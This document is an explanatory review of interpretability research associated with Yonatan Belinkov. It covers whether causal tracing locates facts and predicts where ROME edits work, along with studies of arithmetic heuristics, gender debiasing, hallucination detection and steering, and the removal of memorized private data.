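They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, completes correctly. For each fact and layer, they computed the tracing effect, which is the share of the probability lost to noise that restoring the feed-forward outputs recovered. In one of their examples, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring some layers brought it back to 46.2%, the tracing effect would be (46.2 − 0.1)/(92.3 − 0.1) = 0.5. They then edited each fact with ROME at nine layers and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability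 of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

The tracing effect often peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit in this model. MEMIT, also co-authored by Belinkov, spreads an edit over several layers. At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

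A regression supported the same conclusion. The choice of edit layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, while the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the edit layer raised the total to 94.8%, a gain of only 0.1 percentage points.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most edits worked, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects how poorly edits at the last layer scored. But the result also held when the team scored edits on rephrased prompts and on similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL, another dataset, or a different way of locating facts.

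To make editing more like tracing, they also tested four new tasks: erasing a fact, strengthening it, reproducing the model's answer to the noisy prompt, and forcing the right answer from a noisy prompt. Across these tasks and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average, and adding the tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. Tracing helped most with forcing the right answer from a noisy prompt, which is almost what tracing itself does. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

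This is strong evidence against the third claim, that tracing a fact finds the best layer at which to edit it, at least for short factual prompts in models of this size. It does not refute the first claim, and Hase told Daniel Filan in the interview *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization* that the original tracing results had replicated without trouble. Hase and colleagues also credit tracing with revealing the role of feed-forward layers at the end of the subject's name, and ROME does work better on average at that position than at others.

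The second claim, about storage, is harder to assess. Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up information gradually over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, an edit at layer 6 can succeed even if layer 6 never held the old fact, so its success doesn't show where that fact was stored. They admit that rearranging a transformer's layers does a lot of damage, which is a difficulty for this account because it implies that where information enters ought to matter. Meng and colleagues had cited research that found the order of layers mattered little.

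Filan proposed a simpler reading, that a fact may have no single location. Hase agreed that the experiment had "probably disproved" the simple picture of localized information, and said that researchers needed to trace how information passes from one component to the next. But the regression alone doesn't disprove localization. It shows a mismatch between the layers that tracing identifies and the layers where editing works best, which could occur even if tracing were right about where the model stores a fact.

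### What a successful edit shows about location

Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing results predicted edit success. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked whether a successful edit showed that the behaviour was located where the edit was made. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Earlier work had picked the 16 heads whose activations best allowed a probe to distinguish true answers from false ones. Adding a "truthful" direction to the outputs of those heads made the model more truthful.

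Wang and Veitch initially found evidence supporting the choice of these heads. When they applied the same intervention to 16 random sets of 16 heads, it did far worse, often with no noticeable effect on truthfulness. But the intervention used the same activation statistics that had selected the heads, which could have given the chosen heads an advantage. So they replaced it with a small edit to the model, trained to favour true answers over false ones and allowed to act only through a given set of heads.

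With this better edit, the 16 chosen heads did about as well as an edit that could use every head. Random sets of heads often did just as well. Of 24 single heads sampled, 5 matched the full edit, and none of those five had high probe accuracy. The chosen heads kept a small advantage only on multiple-choice questions, where the model scores fixed answers instead of writing its own.

An edit at a site can therefore work very well without the behaviour being located there in any useful sense, because a good optimizer may find a way to change the output from many places. The same worry applies to ROME, which obtains *v*\* by searching for whatever layer output produces the new answer. But Meng and colleagues also used the same method to edit at other word positions, and those edits generalized poorly or affected similar subjects. This is some evidence that the end of the subject's name is special,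 but much weaker evidence that particular layers are, since ROME can insert a new answer at almost any layer.

Wang and Veitch tested truthfulness and attention heads, so they didn't show that facts are absent from feed-forward weights. Their experiment weakens the case for the second claim where that case relies on successful edits alone. It doesn't affect the first claim, because restoring a clean state tests what the model's own activity carries, without searching for a new value that produces the desired output.

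### Belinkov on "where" and "why"

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* first appeared in January 2023. Later that year, discussing localization in the Azrieli Foundation interview, Belinkov compared a network to an arcade game in which a ball falls through an array of pegs. Most pegs could be removed individually without changing where the ball ends up, but a few act as switches. He said the question of why a model gives an answer is "very much related to the question of 'where'", because finding the switches responsible for an output would explain it.

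He was also surprised that some parts matter so much more than others. "If everything is connected to everything, then computation should be distributed", he said, but for certain inputs a few neurons are far more active than the rest. He recommended remedying gender bias by identifying what the components do and then editing them.

The idea of switches concerns the first claim, since a switch is a component whose state changes the output. The recommendation to edit those same components assumes something closer to the third claim. Hase and colleagues studied facts, so their result doesn't refute the recommendation for bias, but it does mean the recommendation would have to be tested on bias.

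In the abstract of *On Localization in Language Models*, an August 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, Belinkov writes that as models grow, "we seem to be moving further away from a localist view", in which single units stand for single concepts. He argues that researchers can nonetheless characterize individual neurons and attention heads, with examples from memorization, gender bias and factual recall. He says he will also show how such analyses can help make models more robust and up to date. The abstract doesn't mention the evidence against using tracing to choose edit layers.

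The 2024 survey by Mueller and colleagues, including Belinkov and Bau, is more cautious about whole layers. Researchers can test every layer with little compute because there are so few, but each layer encodes many features at once. The survey concludes that layers "have little explanatory power" and work better as starting points for finer analysis or for applications such as model editing. On this view, the layer-level results in the ROME paper could be useful for editing even if they don't explain how the model recalls a fact.

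The survey later says that localization can help with editing even when nobody understands what the located parts do. A footnote adds that, according to Hase and colleagues, causal localizations "do not reflect the optimal locations for editing models". The survey also calls for research on which kinds of unit are best to edit. Hase and colleagues thank Meng and Bau for discussing their methods and conclusions. Apart from the footnote, no direct reply from Belinkov or his ROME co-authors is known, so it is unclear whether he accepts the criticism.

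### How researchers choose where to edit now

The original tracing result also appears in newer models. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, and two diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. In all four, tracing found the same site, in the early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the end of the subject's name, although the effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. Disabling feed-forward layers pointed to the same region.

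Even so, Park and Jo tested edits at different positions and depths instead of relying on tracing to choose the layers. The end of the subject's name was again the best position, but the best layers only partly overlapped with those that tracing had found, so they chose each model's edit layers from the test results. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) combines the two approaches. It uses tracing to pick layers 3 to 10 of Gemma 2 2B, and also reports how eight candidate ranges perform on the same 1,000 edits.

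The traced layer can also depend on how a prompt is worded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with one phrasing, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. These are a few examples, not a systematic test, but if ROME is to change one layer, someone has to choose among the three. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, likewise argue that the assumption that a few units store each fact may be too rigid.

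Some researchers treat such differences as evidence of where knowledge is stored. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in GPT-J, formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule traced to layers 2–4, while specific instances of it traced to layers 13–15. Its method edits the two groups of layers separately. *Moir* (2026) also uses tracing to choose which layers to edit, and reports that the tracing peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after the model was trained to follow instructions. Given the results of Hase and colleagues, edits at layers chosen this way need to be compared with edits at other layers before they count as evidence that tracing helped.

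*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) makes such a comparison in Gemma 3, a model that handles images as well as text. Edits succeeded 95.22% of the time at layers chosen by tracing and 94.77% at the last three layers, so tracing made little difference to the success rate. The gap was larger on a stricter test of generalization, where the traced layers scored 75.01% and the last three layers 70.90%. Choosing layers separately for each input scored 76.25% on that test but did slightly worse than tracing on the ordinary one.

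Other researchers have replaced tracing with signals tied more directly to the edit. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) chooses layers using gradients for both the old and the new fact. *Fisher-Driven Adaptive Locating for Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for layers that are both influential and sensitive to the particular change. Both methods are meant to predict where an edit will work without needing to establish where the model stored the old fact.

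Finding a good location doesn't guarantee a good edit either. In Park and Jo's experiments, one-token answers were easy to change in both kinds of model, but edits with longer answers failed much more often in the diffusion models. The edits had been optimized for completely blank answers, but the model also had to continue from partly filled ones. Including partly filled answers in the optimization, while editing the same site, recovered much of the lost performance.

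## What interpretability has done about bias, hallucination and unwanted knowledge

In the abstract of *AI Interpretability*, a talk listed by Harvard SEAS from his 2025–26 visit to Harvard, Belinkov writes that interpretability has fallen behind the way people use language models and has "had little impact on shortcomings of these models". In a short 2025 talk for FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, he said that interpretability work had so far dealt with simple tasks and small models, and took a lot of effort.

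Belinkov still named three uses for interpretability: basic science, efficient repairs, and monitoring models' new abilities. He left monitoring aside and illustrated the other two with his group's own studies. One study narrowed the gap between how well a model counts from text and from pictures, where it may miscount a zebra's legs. The studies of arithmetic, bias, hallucination and private data show more fully how far understanding a model helps to repair it.

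### Arithmetic: an explanation without a repair

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, including Belinkov as last author, asked whether language models calculate by a general procedure, such as adding in columns, or recall answers from their training data. They gave four models prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and kept the ones that each model completed correctly. To find the circuit responsible for arithmetic, they measured each component's indirect effect by replacing its value with the one it had on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =".

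In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the network produced the answer. This circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96, compared with 1 for the full model. In each of those layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, were enough to get the answers right.

Many of these neurons respond to a recognizable pattern. One is highly active in subtraction problems whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the score of 158. Other neurons, responding to other patterns, also raise that score, and together they make 158 the model's answer. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics", something between an algorithm and memorized answers. It would fit MIB's failure to find a carried digit in a similar Llama model,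 since a model that adds this way may not need one.

To check that the patterns mattered, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on other problems. The model kept much of its accuracy because each answer depends on several types at once. The researchers had defined the types by eye and warned that a model that reads numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

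Nikankin and colleagues also looked at why the model sometimes fails. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than the ones it got right, but those neurons' combined contribution to the correct answer was slightly weaker. This diagnosis didn't lead to a repair, and they concluded that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training or architecture rather than adjustments to a finished model's activations. In another model, Pythia, they found the same mechanism in the earliest training checkpoint that could do arithmetic well. The explanation is scientifically useful, but it is also a reason to doubt that this fault can be repaired as efficiently as Belinkov hopes.

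### Bias that comes back

Vig and colleagues had traced gender bias to particular components of GPT-2. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) instead studied what happens inside a model when its behaviour becomes less biased.

They trained the language model RoBERTa, with a simple classifier on top, to predict people's occupations from short biographies. For some versions, they altered the training data. They either deleted names and words such as "she" and "husband", or repeated or dropped biographies to balance the number of men and women in each occupation. For each occupation, they subtracted the share of men whom the model classified correctly from the share of women, and correlated this difference with the percentage of women in the occupation. A correlation near 1 means that the model favours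 women in mostly female occupations and men in mostly male ones.

They also used Voita and Titov's code-length method to measure how easily a probe could extract gender from the representations. Finally, they froze the language model and retrained only the classifier, this time on the original data.

| Change to the training data | Ease of extracting gender | Bias | Bias after retraining the classifier |
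|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Repeating biographies | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Dropping biographies | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Deleting names and gendered words | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping biographies was by far the best method judged by behaviour alone, but gender remained nearly as easy to extract from the representations as before, and most of the bias came back with the new classifier. In a separate test, training only the classifier on the reduced data also lowered the bias, although this left the language model and its representations unchanged. Deleting gendered words reduced bias much less on this measure, but the small improvement lasted.

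In a second task, the model had to work out whom a pronoun referred to. The researchers added copies of the training sentences with male characters changed to female. The gap in performance between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences fell from 6.63 points to 2.30. After retraining, the gap was 3.67, compared with 6.07 for the model without debiasing. Gender had also become harder to extract.

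These results give some practical value to merely finding that information is present. One classifier may ignore gender, but another built on the same representations can still use it, so a probe can warn engineers before they reuse a model. How well the probe predicts the amount of bias depends on the task. For the pronoun gap, how easily gender could be extracted explained 82% of the variation between models before retraining and 71% afterward. For the occupation measure in the table, it explained only 5% before and 30% afterward.

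The researchers did not remove gender from the representations to see whether the bias disappeared. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) argues that debiasing a representation is viable only if that representation is causally linked to the model's behaviour. Its experiments found such a link in an LSTM's word embeddings, where changing the bias also changed it in later tasks.

### Detecting a false answer and correcting it

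A hallucination is a false answer that a model presents as fact. In Technion's *Meet Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* (2026), Belinkov says he aims to "detect these hallucinations in advance and intervene". His group has made more progress on detecting them than on intervening.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues, with Belinkov as last author, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was right (*LLMs Know More Than They Show*, 2024). They found the clearest signal in the words that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, a probe at that position scored 0.85 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A probe at the end of the response scored 0.71, and the best method using only the model's output probabilities scored 0.75. On mathematics questions, the answer-word probe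 scored 0.92 and the best output-based method scored 0.71.

The probes were much less useful on unfamiliar tasks. When the team trained a probe on one of ten datasets and tested it on another, it rarely beat the output probabilities, which need no probe. It usually beat guessing, which could suggest a general signal of truth, but transfer worked better between tasks that call for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models encode several kinds of truthfulness, and advised caution in using such detectors in practice. A detector can work even if the model never uses the signal, but the signal has to stay accurate on the questions people ask.

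The team also had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose one of the answers. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points for some types of error, especially where the model did not tend to give the right answer. They presented this as a diagnostic tool, not a remedy.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), also co-authored by Belinkov, measured this gap between what a model encodes and what it writes. It paired every correct answer to a question with every incorrect one, and defined knowledge as the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, making eight pairs. Gemma 2's own probabilities put "BMW" first and ranked only three of the eight pairs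 correctly. Asking the model whether each answer was true got five right, and a probe got all eight.

Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe found 40% more knowledge on average than the best method based on outputs. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

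Such answers are hard to use. Taking the model's most likely word at each step gave the right answer 21.2% of the time, and using the probe to choose among 1,000 attempts raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer by hand wherever the model had not produced it, the figure rose to 32.0%. The probe could identify many correct answers that the model almost never writes. "Knowledge" here means that a probe can rank the answers, which does not show whether the model can put that information into words.

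Another approach is to have a model decline to answer when it is unsure. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), with Belinkov as last author, showed that this misses errors a model makes with high certainty. They selected questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again after a harmless introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project. Some answers became wrong. Between 10% and 40% of those errors were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, so declining only below that threshold would not have caught them.

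In *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a team that again included Belinkov tried to correct such errors by steering, which means adding a fixed direction to a model's activations while it runs. They took the difference between the average activations behind correct and wrong answers and added it to the outputs of 48 attention heads. With realistic prompts, this corrected 21.2% of Gemma's errors on questions it had otherwise answered correctly, but only 4.7% on questions it had never got right. For Llama, the figures were 15.8% and 4.9%.

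Simhi and colleagues read the difference as evidence that steering brings out knowledge the model already has. But on questions the models could answer, roughly four out of five errors remained. The team had chosen the heads by how well probes on them separated right answers from wrong ones. Wang and Veitch had found that random heads can work just as well for a similar edit, so the partial success doesn't show where the errors arise.

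Detecting an error, or choosing among answers the model has already written, requires only information that a probe can read out, provided the probe works equally well on new questions. To change an answer by intervening inside the model, a researcher has to show that the intervention affects the output, which is a causal claim. That claim is narrower than an explanation of the error, since steering can work without anyone knowing why the model went wrong.

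Some remedies for hallucination don't require looking inside the model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models guess because training and tests reward guessing more than admitting uncertainty. They propose changing how existing benchmarks are scored. That change suits errors that come from ignorance better than the confident errors Simhi's team found, where the model had the answer and showed little uncertainty to report.

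### Removing private data

Removing memorized personal information is the strongest case for an efficient repair. In *REVS*, Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024) look for neurons that are active on a given prompt and promote the pieces of text to be removed, such as parts of an email address. They convert each neuron's weights into scores for the pieces of text in the model's vocabulary, lower the scores of the unwanted pieces, and convert the result back into weights.

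They tested this on email and web addresses that Llama 3 8B had memorized in its original training, and on invented social security numbers that they had trained it to memorize. They compared REVS with six other methods, three based on model editing and three on further training. The overall score in the table combines how thoroughly a method removed its targets with how many other memorized items survived. For the social security numbers, it also covers prompts they had not used for the removal.

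| Data | REVS, overall | Best other method, overall | Other items surviving REVS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social security numbers | 89.6 | 37.0 | 82.2 |
| Email addresses | 62.4 | 50.3 | 65.7 |
| Web addresses | 44.3 | 28.0 | 30.9 |

The last column shows that the removal was far from precise on naturally memorized data. After the web address edits, the model could reproduce fewer than a third of the addresses it was meant to keep. Its general knowledge hardly changed, but removing the social security numbers lowered its score on a mathematics test from 47.8% to 44.2%.

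Ashuach and colleagues also tried to recover the deleted text from the model's intermediate layers. REVS resisted these attacks better than the other methods on every dataset except email addresses in Llama, where it came a close second. The researchers did not train probes to look for leftover traces, but listed this as future work. Such probing matters because, as the debiasing study shows, information can remain in a model after its behaviour has changed.

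They did compare their way of choosing neurons with alternatives, which the dispute over ROME had shown to be necessary. It worked better than choosing neurons at random, by gradients, or by either of its two criteria alone, so in this case knowing what particular neurons do helped to decide where to edit. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025), also with Belinkov as last author, used sparse autoencoder features to suppress dangerous biological and cybersecurity knowledge in two models. In most comparisons, it did less harm to related safe knowledge than two rival methods.

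### Whether control requires understanding

Belinkov increasingly justifies this work by the need to control AI. In 2023 he told the Azrieli Foundation that for much of his career the alignment problem (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) had "seemed so far-fetched and so remote". He had recently come to think that scientists and legislators should take it more seriously and consider longer-term risks alongside present ones such as bias. At a conference in May 2025, he said that if people don't understand how AI systems work, "we won't be able to control them later" (Technion, 2025).

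His group's results support a more limited claim. Dropping biographies from the training data made a model's behaviour less biased without anyone understanding the model, so some control is possible without interpretability. But probing the model revealed a risk that the improvement might not last, which its behaviour alone did not show. In that study, understanding was more useful for checking a repair than for finding one. REVS is a better example of insight leading to a repair.

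Other interpretability researchers share Belinkov's concern about the lack of practical impact. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) raise it in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. Several of them have published with Belinkov, but he is not an author of the paper. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights guide decisions that people would not otherwise have made, for purposes beyond interpretability itself. They grade it by how precisely it specifies an action and how well it tests that action. They also cite earlier calls for demonstrable results, including one from 2025 by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and colleagues.

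In his FAR.AI talk, Belinkov asked for new algorithms and tools, more automation and better evaluation. Orgad and colleagues instead argue that the main gap is in evaluation, not methods, because researchers can publish a new technique without showing that it is useful for anything. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who described the work as insufficiently actionable.

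Orgad and colleagues want researchers to compare their methods with simple alternatives such as prompting and further training, which often steer models better than interpretability methods do. REVS does well by this standard, since it beat further training on all three kinds of data. The steering results for hallucination are weaker evidence, because the figures compare two kinds of error instead of comparing steering with a simpler remedy. The arithmetic study explains the most about how a model works but offers no tested way to act on its findings. Orgad and colleagues still defend such exploratory work, pointing out that editing methods drew on earlier research into how feed-forward layers store information.

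Access is a further obstacle because most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, which the developers of the most powerful models often keep private. Belinkov told Lang (2025), in *Kempner Institute Welcomes Yonatan Belinkov and Daphna Weinshall as Visiting Scholars*, that he wanted to extend the work to "more realistic use cases". The repairs described here were all tested on models with publicly available weights, the largest of which had 9 billion parameters.
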